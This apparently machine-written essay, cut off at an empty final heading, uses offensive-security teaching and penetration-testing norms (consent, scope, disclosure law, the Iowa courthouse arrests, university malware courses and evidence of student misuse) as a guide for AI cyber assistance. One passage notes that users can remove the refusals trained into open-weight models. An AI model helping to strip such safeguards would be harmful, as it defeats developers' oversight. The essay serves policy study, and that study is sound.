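# Offensive Security Training Norms as a Guide for AI Cyber Assistance

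## What is offensive security, and why is it taught?

Offensive security is the practice of attacking computer systems to make them safer. Its practitioners look for weaknesses as a criminal would, normally with the owner's permission, and report what they find to the people who can fix it. Companies and governments employ these specialists, and universities train them. The training is awkward because it means teaching people to break into computers.

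### The basic terms

Suppose a medical clinic runs a website where patients read their appointment letters. A programmer's oversight lets logged-in patients also open letters addressed to other patients. That oversight is a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of such flaws, defines the term more broadly in *Vulnerability*, as any conditions that allow a breach of an explicit or implicit security policy. The clinic's flaw therefore counts even if nobody wrote down that patients may not read each other's letters. A vulnerability can lead to anything from a leaked letter to the loss of control over a computer, or to bodily injury if the computer runs a machine.

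An *exploit* is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses a vulnerability. At the clinic, it might be a few clicks, but an exploit for a well-defended system can take a specialist months to develop. A *proof of concept* is a minimal exploit written to show that a vulnerability is real. At the clinic, a careful finder would open only one letter, ideally one addressed to a patient the clinic had invented for testing.

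If the clinic hires a firm to attack its website and find the weaknesses, that is a *penetration test*. The systems, methods and dates that the clinic's permission covers are the test's *scope*. Many organisations also run scanners, programs that compare a system with lists of known flaws. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for US federal agencies, explains that a scanner finds only possible flaws, while a tester confirms a flaw by exploiting it. Most penetration testers also look for flaws that do more harm in combination. One flaw exposes the letters, another gives access to a staff account, and the two together open the whole patient register. A series of steps like this, from first contact to the attacker's goal, is an *attack chain*. Because testers carry out real attacks, they can damage the systems they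 test, and Scarfone and colleagues warn that even experienced testers cannot remove that risk entirely.

A *red team* imitates a real attacker to test an organisation's defences, again with permission. The clinic's red team might play a gang that steals medical records, and the clinic would learn whether its staff noticed. NIST, the US standards agency, says in its glossary entry *red team* that the team should demonstrate what a successful attack does and what works for the defenders. WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026) traces the idea to US military planners, who appointed "enemy" teams to find holes in their own strategies.

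Most students first encounter attacks in *capture the flag* (CTF) competitions, where players attack systems that the organisers built for the purpose. The organisers hide strings of text, called flags, inside those systems, and players submit the flags they find as proof of success. A CTF version of the clinic would have the same flaw, but the patients would be imaginary and one of their letters would contain a flag.

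### Why defenders learn to attack

The argument for teaching attack starts with the routine work of checking vulnerability reports. Someone who writes to a clinic to say that its letters are exposed may be right, partly right or making it up. CERT/CC's *Report Validation* treats a vulnerability report as an assertion and describes replicating its main claims as an important step in handling it. CERT/CC therefore advises software makers to give their analysts virtual machines, a test network and debugging tools, which provide a safe place to carry out the attack.

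This sorting can take up much of a defender's time. The volunteers who maintain cURL, a networking tool used by billions of devices, received a record number of reports in 2025, many of them AI-generated. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) states that about 5% of all the reports were valid, compared with a long-run rate of 15%. CERT/CC accepts that a short description or a screenshot is enough in easy cases. The need for a reconstruction grows with the complexity of the flaw.

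Reproducing a flaw also shows how serious it is, such as whether the website exposes one letter or all of them, and whether a stranger can read them or only a registered patient. Software makers receive more reports than they can act on, so those with limited staff need a way to judge which bugs are dangerous. The *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (McDaniel and Koushanfar, 2023), a research agenda written for the US National Science Foundation, gives this need as one of its main reasons for funding research on attack. After the programmer announces a repair, somebody has to try the attack again to see whether it now fails, because the repair may have hidden the other patients' letters from view without preventing anyone from opening them. CERT/CC lists confirming the fix among the tasks of the repair phase.

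A broader version of the argument is that people who have never attacked anything design poor defences. McDaniel and Koushanfar's best example is kCTF, a programme in which Google invites outsiders to break into a replica of part of its own infrastructure and pays up to $133,337 for a success. Google pays even when the exploit uses a vulnerability that is already public, because it wants the technique. Its engineers study each technique and build defences against the whole class. Google evidently learns something from these attacks, but the example concerns a few engineers who design defences. Showing that every computing student needs the same skill would take a further argument.

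Leon Johnson, a security analyst at the University of Texas at San Antonio, argued in 2007 that purely defensive teaching "is not enough", according to The Register's *Teaching hacking helps students, professors say*. *The Ethics of Hacking* (Radziwill, Romano and colleagues, 2015) reports that Ronald Pike interviewed 206 security professionals for a 2013 paper and found unanimous support for including hacking in the curriculum. Pike's finding is good evidence that employers want the skill, but only weak evidence that teaching it makes anyone safer, because the people he interviewed already earned their living by it.

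### The objection from crime

Knowledge of this kind is *dual use*, meaning it can be used for both defence and attack. A student who can open another patient's letter through a security flaw could report the flaw or blackmail the patient.

McDaniel and Koushanfar recall that in the mid-2000s many companies opposed attack classes because they thought students would turn to crime. The University of Calgary drew criticism for courses in which students wrote viruses and built spam networks. Radziwill and colleagues set out the objection that young students may not yet have the judgement these skills demand. They cite cases of student misconduct and interviews with six criminal hackers, who had mostly begun out of curiosity, were rarely caught, and came to believe that harmless rule-breaking was acceptable. They also consider Courtney Falk's argument that breaking into systems without permission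 is wrong even when the intruder means to help the owner. They reason that, on Falk's view, if nobody should do it, nobody should teach it. But penetration testers use the same techniques with permission, so a ban on unauthorised intrusion does not settle whether to teach those techniques.

Radziwill and colleagues favour teaching offensive security. They argue that hackers will exist whatever universities do, and that those who teach themselves are less likely to consider ethics. This is plausible, but they don't compare taught and self-taught hackers to support it. McDaniel and Koushanfar report that exercises in which students break into systems in controlled settings are now routine. This shows that universities stopped worrying about such teaching, but they may not have had good reason to.

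The strength of the objection depends largely on what a course adds. If a would-be criminal can learn the same material from free sources, a lecture adds little, and cancelling it mostly deprives future defenders. The objection is stronger when the material is hard to find or hard to understand without a teacher. Scale also matters, because one graduate who turns to crime can harm a great many people. Two studies of hacking education that Happe and colleagues review, one by Pike and one by Jamil and Khan, both conclude that competent defenders need to learn attack, and that institutions should combine the teaching with codes of conduct, supervision and certification.

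### Four decisions

When the answer is "yes, under conditions", the conditions determine what is allowed. Anyone who sets a norm in this field, whether in a university syllabus or a testing firm's contract, makes four decisions. The table shows a cautious and a permissive choice for each, using the clinic's flaw as the example.

| Decision | Cautious answer | Permissive answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is taught | How the flaw arises and how to repair it | A working exploit |
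| To whom | Staff of a security firm, after background checks | Anyone who signs up |
| Against which targets | A replica with invented patients | The live website, with the clinic's permission |
| What happens to the findings | A private report to the clinic | Immediate publication of every detail |

Few norms are cautious on every decision, and they do not need to be, because strictness on one decision allows freedom on another. The organisers of a CTF can let strangers practise real techniques because the targets hold nobody's data. A penetration tester works on a live website with real people's data, so the contract names the testers, fixes the scope and keeps the report private. A rule that looks reckless on one of the four decisions may be sensible given the other three.

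The last row is the most openly disputed. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the finder reports a vulnerability privately to the maker and publishes it after a fix or an agreed deadline. Under *full disclosure*, the finder publishes the details at once, whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC observes that disputes over disclosure tend to concern timing, the amount of detail and the audience. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) reduces the process to asking what to do with the information and whom else to tell, which the finder repeats until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell.

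### Language models and their limits

AI developers now face the same four decisions. Their products are *language models*, programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from an AI system, which combines a model with other parts such as a user interface or a content filter. The distinction matters here because a developer can restrict help with hacking either in the model itself or in the other parts of the system.

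A *refusal* is the model's own decision not to carry out a request. A *safeguard classifier* is a separate AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. The two may look identical to a tester who asks for a proof of concept of the clinic's flaw, because either way the tester doesn't get one. But the developer can adjust a classifier without changing the model, while changing what the model refuses generally means training or instructing it differently.

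An *agent* is a model that uses tools and carries out many steps with little or no human supervision. An ordinary chatbot asked about the clinic describes what a tester might check, while an agent can visit the website, check it, react to what it finds and write the report.

An *open-weight model* is one whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. It runs without a classifier unless the user installs one, and Happe and colleagues note that users can also remove the refusals trained into the model.

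### Why AI developers look to this profession

The first reason to use security training norms as a guide is the security profession's experience. CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of vulnerabilities since 1988, and the makers of attack tools have argued about dual use since the 1990s. AI developers now face the same problem. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, writes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that the capability that lets an attacker find a weakness also lets a defender find and patch it first. Its members have already borrowed the security profession's practice of threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might attack and by what route, and its frameworks for dividing an attack into stages. Developers can then ask at which stages a model would give the most *uplift*, meaning how much more a person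 can do with AI than without it.

The other reason is that security professionals are customers. They began using language models for their work soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, as Happe and colleagues recount. Mozilla counted 423 security fixes in its Firefox browser in April 2026, while using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. A restriction aimed at criminals also affects these professionals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that curbing harmful uses can slow the development of defensive tools, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Some developers respond with *verified access*, which relaxes a model's cyber restrictions for users whose identity and work they have checked.

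Some researchers go further and treat the model itself as the student. The title of one paper, *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), applies the old argument for hacking courses to AI agents. Happe and colleagues similarly observe that writing a traditional exploit means solving one problem against one target, while building an agent is closer to teaching a class, because the builder supplies general tactics and tools without specifying a target.

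The same paper points to a weakness in the comparison. Security professionals traditionally learned the field's ethics along with its techniques over years of education and work. Someone who has a model write the exploit can skip those years, and so misses the ethical training and often also lacks the technical skill to tell whether the code will do only what they intended.

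## What permits a penetration tester to attack a system?

A penetration tester may attack a clinic's website because the clinic has agreed to it. The tester may type the same commands as a thief, but in law the clinic's agreement counts for more than the tester's skill or good intentions. Much of the profession's routine work is therefore recording exactly who agreed to what.

### From contract to report

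Two guides set out the routine: NIST SP 800-115, by Scarfone and colleagues, and the Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES), which a group of working testers wrote for their own trade.

Under PTES, the client signs a permission-to-test document before testing starts. The document describes the scope, confirms that the client knows what the testers will do, and warns that systems may become unstable. Scarfone and colleagues want signatures from both a senior manager, such as the chief information officer, and the test team's leader. Support from the clinic's website administrator does not count as the clinic's permission.

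PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* calls defining the scope one of the most important and most overlooked parts of a test. The clinic would list its internet addresses and set start and end dates. Someone then has to find out who owns each item on the list. The website probably runs on a hosting company's computers, and the payment page may belong to another firm, and the clinic cannot consent for either company. Under PTES, testers check ownership before they begin, because a client can easily supply a wrong address and the tester would then attack a stranger's system.

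The scope sets where testers may go, and the *rules of engagement* govern their conduct there. NIST (2008), summarising SP 800-115, describes these rules as detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties establish before a test starts. The clinic might forbid anything that could take the website offline during opening hours, and it might specify which lies the testers may tell the receptionists.

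PTES calls for emergency contacts on both sides, and the template in SP 800-115 adds criteria for halting a test and a procedure for resuming it. A tester would need these if the appointment system crashed, or if there were signs that a real intruder had already got in.

Some clients want to know whether their staff would notice an attack, so they keep the test secret. Scarfone and colleagues accept this if upper management knows and approves. They add that some organisations appoint a trusted third party, who can check whether an alarm comes from the test before anyone reacts. That helps only if the people responding to the alarm know whom to ask.

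A successful test gives the testers data a thief would want, including patients' letters, passwords and a list of ways into the system. The SP 800-115 template therefore covers how testers gather, store, transmit and destroy data. PTES tells them to encrypt it and to clean their machines between clients. It also warns them not to open some records, such as health records, even when they can reach them. The final report has a summary for managers and a technical part that lets the clinic's staff reproduce and repair each flaw. The technical part would also help an intruder, so it normally goes only to the client.

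### The law behind the paperwork

The main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or beyond the authorisation one has, and obtain information from it. The Act has no exception for people who mean well, so Salesforce warns in its online training on penetration testing that unauthorised testing is illegal even when the tester intends no harm.

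For years, lawyers disagreed about what "exceeding" meant. A broad reading might have made it a federal crime to break a website's terms of use. The Supreme Court chose a narrower reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police officer who looked up a number plate for money. Under that reading, a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, but not by misusing information they were entitled to open. This test is hard to apply to the clinic's flaw, because a patient has a valid account and no technical barrier protects the other patients' letters. The Court did not decide whether a written prohibition is enough to put something off limits.

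In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Act. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must also try to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to make such systems safer. Finding flaws to extort the owner does not qualify, even if the finder calls it research, according to Legal News (2022). Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before bringing any charge under the Act, and must inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to proceed against its advice.

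The policy may have changed few charging decisions. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes it as formalizing a position the department had long held informally. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that it has no effect on civil lawsuits under the Act. The policy also does not bind state prosecutors. A researcher without permission therefore depends on prosecutors choosing not to bring charges, while a tester who stays within the owner's permission has not committed the offence.

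In the United Kingdom, the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* makes unauthorised access an offence even if the intruder takes nothing and damages nothing. Section 3A, added later, makes it an offence to make or supply a program intending that someone use it for a hacking offence, or to supply one believing that someone is likely to do so. The word "likely" causes difficulty, because a scanner that thousands of administrators use will also reach some criminals. Under their guidance, prosecutors in England and Wales consider whether the maker designed the tool mainly for crime, and whether it has a legitimate market and wide legitimate use. Anyone who hands out such tools, including a teacher, has a reason to record who received them and why.

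Campaigners have argued since January 2020 that the Act risks criminalising security professionals, according to Computer Weekly's timeline. They sometimes need to access a computer without explicit permission, according to Computer Weekly's report on a minister's promise to change the law. The minister proposed a "statutory defence" for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they meet certain safeguards. In February 2026 the opposition spokesman Ben Spencer was still trying to make the government review whether one was needed, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026).

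By May 2026 the government had included the reform in its planned National Security Bill. In *Campaign welcomes King's Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, the CyberUp Campaign called this a "turning point", but said the test would be whether the bill contained a clear and workable defence. Jen Ellis, an independent adviser to the government, told The Record the proposal was "much narrower" than the protection researchers had hoped for. Part of the dispute seems to concern credentials, since the National Cyber Security Centre declined to say how many of its own staff hold chartered status. Without a statutory defence, a British prosecutor may still drop a case because the defendant acted in good faith, but the defendant cannot use good faith as a defence to the charge.

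### The Iowa courthouse case

In the early hours of 11 September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn set off an alarm in the Dallas County courthouse in Iowa. They worked for Coalfire, a security firm that the state's court administration had hired to test its buildings and computer systems. KrebsOnSecurity's *Iowa Prosecutors Drop Charges Against Men Hired to Test Their Security* (2020) describes the contract, which let them impersonate staff, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas, but forbade them to force doors open or interfere with alarms. The two men waited for the police and showed the deputies a letter describing the job and listing state employees' mobile numbers. The deputies called some of those employees and seemed satisfied.

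Then the county sheriff, Chad Leonard, arrived. The testers had said they used a tool to open the door, and Leonard took this to mean they had forced it. He also accused them of trying to turn off the alarm, which Coalfire denies. One contact on the letter did not answer the phone, and another said he did not believe the men had permission for a physical intrusion. The testers spent nearly a day in jail. The initial charges were felony burglary and possession of burglary tools. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass and dropped the case in January 2020.

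The client and the testers disagreed about what the client had ordered. *De Mercurio and Wynn's Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County* (2026) says that the courts specifically asked for covert entry after hours. Court officials said soon after the arrest that they had wanted a test of electronic access to records, not "forced entry into a building". But the Associated Press (2019) reported at the time that the contract seemed to outline plans for break-ins. A law firm that the court hired to investigate found the wording ambiguous on after-hours testing and no ill intent on either side, according to a later Associated Press report (2019).

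The investigators also found that the state courts appeared to control security in the courtrooms and judges' chambers, but it was unclear whether their authority extended to the rest of the county's building. Clearer wording about hours would not have solved this problem. Leonard insisted that only he could authorise such a test, according to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026). Coalfire's chief executive, Tom McAndrew, told KrebsOnSecurity that the firm had not known that the state owned some things and the county others. PTES has testers check who owns an internet address, but nobody seems to have done the same for the courthouse.

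Chris Nickerson, who founded another testing firm, blamed poor planning and contract management for putting testers at risk. He said the trade had never written down the questions newcomers should ask, such as whether the city, the state and the building's owner all agree. McAndrew also saw no industry standard for these legal problems, and expected Coalfire to require public clients in future to inform law enforcement in advance.

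Iowa's chief justice responded in October 2019 by banning physical break-ins and after-hours entry by testers. He also ordered legal review of every contract and consultation with sheriffs. The review and consultation address what went wrong, but the ban stops a type of test that had produced results. The two men had also entered the Polk County courthouse and the state's judicial building. Officials say they went undetected, but the testers say a state trooper found them in the judicial building, checked their authorisation and let them carry on. The men, who sell this kind of testing, argue that Iowa's restrictions leave weaknesses undiscovered, and their results in Iowa support that argument.

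In January 2026 Dallas County and Leonard, the defendants in the men's lawsuit, agreed to pay them $600,000. The men's lawyer, Diaz (2026), describes the terms in *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard* as a payment in return for ending the suit. The testers say the settlement confirms that their work was authorised, but a settlement is not a court ruling, and this one leaves open who could have given permission for the whole building. The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research would not have protected them, because Iowa charged them with burglary and trespass under state law.

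### Standing permission for strangers

A *bug bounty* is a public offer to pay for reports of vulnerabilities. If the clinic ran one, it would publish a page listing the systems anyone may test, the methods it forbids and, often, the conditions for publishing a finding. Finders don't negotiate terms and usually don't need a certificate. A *vulnerability disclosure policy* can give the same permission without payment.

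These pages often contain *safe-harbour* terms, in which the organisation authorises research within its rules and promises not to take legal action over it. In 2020 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered civilian federal agencies to publish disclosure policies containing this commitment. It also forbade them to limit testing to vetted people or US citizens. The Pentagon had started more cautiously in 2016, with a bounty that involved registration and background screening and covered a short list of public websites. More than 1,400 people registered, and the Pentagon accepted 138 reports as valid. Later that year it opened a disclosure policy to everyone.

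Letting strangers test systems on these terms adds little risk. Criminals probe public websites anyway, and the rules typically require testers to stop once they have shown that a flaw exists. The organisation can also check a report without knowing anything about its author.

A safe harbour binds only the organisation that offers it, so the clinic cannot make promises for its hosting company or stop a prosecutor from bringing charges. Permission also has to come before access. In 2016 two hackers copied the data of 57 million Uber passengers and drivers and demanded money. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme and had them sign a non-disclosure agreement. In 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's former security chief, of covering up the breach. An appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025 and rejected the argument that the agreement had authorised the intrusion retroactively.

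### What a certificate proves

A client who commissions a private test often cannot judge the testers' ability, and gives them far more access than bounty hunters get. Many clients therefore ask for certificates, which some AI developers also accept as evidence when they vet users. The best-known certificates for individuals are the OSCP, from the training company OffSec, and the GPEN, from the certification body GIAC. CREST, an industry body, examines individual testers and also accredits their firms. The NCSC approves firms to test government systems and critical infrastructure through its CHECK scheme.

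| Credential | Proof of skill | Rules of conduct | Background check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCP | Nearly 24 hours of attacks on a practice network, then a written report | Mainly exam rules | Proof of identity only |
| GPEN | Three-hour supervised exam, including practical tasks | GIAC's code of ethics | Proof of identity only |
| CREST registration | Exams for testers, and a review of the firm's methods | Codes of conduct with a complaints process | Mainly the employer's job |
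| CHECK | Recognised qualifications for testers | Scheme rules that bind the firm | Government security clearance |

An OSCP holder has shown persistence and technical skill on machines that OffSec built for the exam. Since OffSec owns the network, the candidate never has to work out who may consent to the attack, a question that caused trouble for two experienced testers in Iowa. A code of conduct is a promise about future behaviour, and its value depends on whether the body that issued it investigates complaints and expels people. A background check can reveal a criminal record or heavy debts, but an offender who has never been caught will usually pass.

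### Trusted professionals who turned to crime

In 2025 US prosecutors charged two men who had worked for firms that help victims of cyberattacks. Ryan Goldberg managed incident response at the security firm Sygnia, and Kevin Martin negotiated with ransomware gangs for DigitalMint, according to CyberScoop. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2023 the two men and Angelo Martino, another DigitalMint negotiator, attacked several US organisations with ransomware from a gang called BlackCat. The gang took 20% of any ransom for the use of its software and extortion platform, according to the Justice Department's *Two Americans Who Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Using ALPHV BlackCat Ransomware Sentenced*. One victim paid about $1.2 million, and the attackers leaked patient data from a doctor's office. Goldberg and Martin pleaded guilty and were each sentenced to four years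 in prison in April 2026.

Martino also sold BlackCat confidential details of the negotiating positions of his employer's clients, so that it could demand as much as each client would pay. CyberScoop's *Former DigitalMint ransomware negotiator who duped clients sentenced to 70 months* puts the total extorted from five companies at $75.3 million. In July 2026, a judge sentenced him to 70 months. DigitalMint cooperated with investigators and says it knew nothing of the scheme, according to Engadget's *A ransomware negotiator who colluded with attackers to scam victims was sentenced*.

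Three offenders are too few to show how often security professionals commit crimes, and none of these men was abusing a permission to test. But their case does show where credentials and checks fall short. According to the Justice Department's *Florida Ransomware Negotiator Who Extorted and Attacked Multiple U.S. Victims Sentenced*, DigitalMint hired Martin after the conspiracy had begun. A check for past convictions would not have revealed it. The prosecutors stressed the men's special skills, but BlackCat supplied the ransomware, and Martino needed no exploit to pass on what his clients had told him. Stricter limits on which employees could see a client's negotiating position might have hindered him more than any exam or code of conduct.

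## How do courses decide what to teach and to whom?

University teachers must decide how much to show students who mostly lack the certificates and references that a testing firm can ask of job applicants. Universities manage the risk of misuse with entry requirements, signed agreements, isolated laboratories, and lessons in law and ethics, while companies that sell similar lessons online usually require little more than payment.

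### Content and admission

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign computer networks, gives a five-year designation to universities that teach *cyber operations*. The term covers collecting intelligence from computer systems, exploiting them and responding to attacks, for agencies with the legal authority to do so. Under NSA's *Criteria for Measurement for CAE in Cyber Operations Fundamental*, a student must complete ten mandatory topics and at least four optional ones. The programme must be in a technically demanding department, such as computer science, and its students must also learn the policy, law and ethics of the work.

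Much of what these courses teach is ordinary, difficult computing. An older NSA list, *Academic Requirements for Designation as a Center of Academic Excellence*, starts with low-level programming languages, which control a computer's processor and memory directly, and lists exploit development among the jobs that need them. The required courses in Carnegie Mellon University's *Cyber Operations Specialization* include secure coding, telecommunications, cyber law and ethics, and reverse engineering, which means taking finished software apart to learn how it works.

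NSA's *Criteria for Measurement for CAE in Cyber Operations Advanced* tells schools to check that students have the knowledge they need to follow the course, and any documented process will do. None of the NSA's ten criteria requires a background check on students. Carnegie Mellon University limits its cyber operations certificate to students on its master's degree in information security, and accepts international students. A hard degree probably deters anyone who wants a quick route to crime, but it doesn't reveal the intentions of the people who finish it.

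Commercial courses rarely have even that filter. In *Ethical Hacking*, a series from the online training company Pluralsight, Hunt explains how attackers knock services offline and how defenders can protect them. A subscriber to a course like this generally needs a way to pay but no transcript. Many subscribers already work in security. In Bahn and Echemendia's debate, *Ethical hacking courses fail to provide practical information to security professionals*, Ken Bahn of James Madison University argued that such people can already cause havoc for their employers, so any hacking course for them needs "a strong dose of ethics". Ralph Echemendia, from the training company Intense School, replied that companies save money by testing their own systems, which may be true but does not address Bahn's worry.

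### The Calgary virus course

In 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course in which students would write *malware* (software designed to do harm), including viruses, which copy themselves from one computer to another. IT World Canada reported that the university expected sixteen students.

The antivirus industry strongly opposed the course. In a joint statement quoted in eWeek's *Virus writing course stirs controversy*, two associations of antivirus professionals argued that students could instead dissect the many viruses already in circulation, or write a safe program that showed how an infection gets in but could not reproduce. Jan Hruska, chief executive of the antivirus company Sophos, said that virus writers need not apply for jobs there. John Aycock, who designed the course, believed that a professional who stops viruses should also be able to write one, according to Virus Bulletin's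 *School without thought* (2003). Times Higher Education's *PC virus course is 'likely to backfire'* (2003) reported that the university refused to drop the course.

The associations had a good point about the safe substitute. To answer it, Aycock would have had to show that students learn something from writing the reproducing part of a virus that they cannot learn by dissecting someone else's. *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) explains how to stop a student's virus from escaping but leaves teaching methods aside.

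Only graduate students and senior undergraduates could take the course. They had to sign an agreement drafted by the university's lawyers, and anyone who preferred not to sign could transfer to another computer science course without penalty. About a tenth of the course covered law, including a guest lecture from a practising lawyer, and another tenth covered ethics, including a written assignment. Students began working in the laboratory only after these lessons.

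Students could work on their code only in the laboratory, a brick-walled room with card locks, a door alarm, two cameras and no outside network connection. Aycock and Barker based its rules on those for biohazard laboratories. Nobody could carry a phone, laptop or disk past a line of bright tape on the floor, and Aycock conspicuously left his own phone behind it. Every piece of malware had to include a mechanism to stop it from running on other machines or after December 2003. Students worked in pairs, and both partners had to type their passwords to start a session, so a student who wanted to misuse a machine needed an accomplice.

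*Teaching network security* describes other university courses that had used isolated laboratories and signed agreements. Aycock and Barker's contribution was to treat the human precautions as part of the laboratory's security. They had outsiders review the arrangements. They did not measure whether the lectures, the agreement or the pairing changed anyone's behaviour, but listed such a measurement as worth trying. They also admitted that if a virus escaped, they might not reach the right people at antivirus companies quickly.

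Industry opinion softened within a few years. When Calgary added a course on spam and spyware, the head of the security company SurfControl said he would rather hire an engineer who had already studied them, according to EDUCAUSE's *University Offers Spam and Spyware Writing Course*.

### George Ledin's course at Sonoma State

George Ledin, a computer scientist at Sonoma State University in California, wanted malware taught in every computer science degree. Schneier, in *Teaching Viruses and Worms*, quotes a 2005 essay in which Ledin compared programming a virus to a surgeon's clinical experience, which no amount of reading can replace. Ledin then taught a malware course. Bohemian's *Virtual Virtues* (2008) describes the final presentations of six students, one of whom presented a few lines of code that could cripple a computer protected by popular antivirus software.

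A *Newsweek* article that August revived the dispute over teaching students to write malware. *Malware writing teacher revives old rows* (Virus Bulletin, 2008) reports that Ledin's classes focused on avoiding detection, as a criticism of the antivirus industry. *Malware How-to's Part of Computer Science Class* (Patrizio, 2008) collected the replies. Joe Telafici of McAfee said getting past antivirus software proved nothing, because anyone can evade a program that looks for patterns from known malware. Randy Abrams of ESET said writing a virus was so easy that any student past the first few courses should be able to do it, and that the time spent on it was worthless.

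Abrams's objection weakens the industry's earlier one. If any competent student can write a virus, then Ledin gave criminals very little, and the remaining complaint is that the class was a poor use of time. Ledin himself said that virus writers did not need his course. In his better argument, about expertise, he compared computing graduates who leave malware to the antivirus companies with doctors who leave every decision to drug companies. Abrams agreed that IT staff knew too little about security, but denied that writing viruses would teach them. Neither man compared graduates who had written viruses with graduates who had not.

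Ledin also said that no one else was teaching such a course, which was an exaggeration. Calgary had started teaching one five years earlier, and Ford and Allen wrote *Malware teaching considered harmful?* (2008) as teachers of malware courses at the Florida Institute of Technology.

Sonoma State's course put more weight on ethics than on physical security. John Sullins, a philosopher who advised on it, worried that students who practise thinking like criminals may lose some of their moral judgement, as an undercover police officer can. His paper *A Case Study in Malware Research Ethics Education* describes a syllabus that begins with a professional code and moves on to ethical theory and personal virtue, because malware researchers meet situations that no code foresees. Teachers assess students through discussion, written reflections and an exam. An exam can test whether students understand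 an ethical argument, but not whether they will act on it. Some universities provide less than this. In Times Higher Education's *Should I be worried about where my cybersecurity students will end up?*, a teacher complains that official guidance on ethical hacking amounts to staying out of legal trouble, mainly to protect the university.

Schneier reports that no new malware escaped from Ledin's class. That is reassuring about the containment, but a class this small would probably have produced no criminals whatever Ledin taught. A reply to Ledin in *Let's Teach Malware When It's Ready*, in Communications of the ACM, accepted malware as an elective but opposed making it compulsory because an undergraduate degree should teach people how to think. An elective also limits the training to students who want it, which helps only if they want it for their careers.

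### What students did after the labs

The most direct evidence on misuse comes from Zouheir Trabelsi of United Arab Emirates University. In *Switch's CAM Table Poisoning Attack*, Trabelsi (2012) had students practise disrupting a switch, the device that passes data between computers on a local network, and then preventing the attack. Each time students did the attack exercise, malicious traffic of this type against the university's own switches "increased considerably". An earlier case study of exercises on blocking and intercepting connections, *Hands-on lab exercises implementation of DoS and MiM attacks* (Trabelsi, 2011), had called for every IT security course to include a basic discussion of law and ethics. The 2012 paper gives the rise in traffic as a reason to do so.

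Trabelsi and McCoey (2016), in *Ethical hacking in information security curricula*, combined logs of students' malicious activity with a survey. They concluded that there is "potentially a high risk" of inappropriate and illegal behaviour after students are taught ethical hacking, but still recommended teaching it, provided that students also practise defence and the university takes steps to limit misuse and its own liability. Trabelsi, McCoey and Wang, in *Teaching Offensive Lab Skills*, reached the same conclusion from the same kinds of data. Two papers on other attacks, *Using network packet generators and Snort rules* and *Teaching DNS spoofing attack*, report both better student performance and ethical concerns.

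A single rise in one type of attack on the switches after a lesson could be chance, but the repeated rises probably mean that students went and tried what they had been taught. These were real attacks on equipment that other people relied on. *Is it Safe?* had already warned that course tools can break a university's network rules and urged departments to isolate the students who use them. A sealed room like Calgary's can contain a virus, but students can still use what they learned after they leave.

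It is much harder to say how dangerous those students were. A rise in malicious traffic doesn't show how many people were responsible, because one person who repeats an attack all evening can generate more traffic than twenty who each try once. Logs also don't record motive, so a student who wants to harm the university looks much like one practising carelessly for an exam. Attacks from home, or by students skilled enough to avoid notice, may never appear in campus logs.

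Researchers can survey students about their motives, but students have reasons not to admit to an offence, and those who did nothing wrong may be more willing to answer. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. If one class did the attack exercise, a similar class only heard a lecture about it, and both then attacked the switches equally often, cancelling the exercise would deprive students of practice without protecting anyone. Without that comparison, the logs link misuse to the exercise but can't show what a different way of teaching would have changed. The reported gains in student performance also lack a control group. Logs and surveys taken around the time of a course also can't show whether a student who disrupts a switch will be committing crimes a decade later.

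Timo Hynninen, who teaches at Laurea University of Applied Sciences in Finland, reached a more comforting conclusion in *Student Perceptions of Ethics in Cybersecurity Education*. He read 110 end-of-course reflections from beginners whose exercises were mostly attacks. By his count, 106 described their new skills in an ethically sound way, and he dismisses the "horror scenarios" about such teaching as largely a non-issue for his students.

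The figure of 106 is generous. Only 76 reflections contained any ethical statement, even an implicit one, so at least 30 counted as sound without one. In the final year Hynninen added questions about legal and illegal uses to the exercises, and the share of reflections with an ethical statement rose from 68% to 88%. The share with an explicit statement stayed just under 40%, so the rise came from remarks that he had to interpret, and he classified them alone. He had no control group, and he acknowledges that students may write what a teacher wants to hear. Trabelsi's evidence deserves more weight on the question of misuse, because it concerns what somebody did on a network rather than what students wrote for a teacher.

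### Peer groups, and the case for waiting

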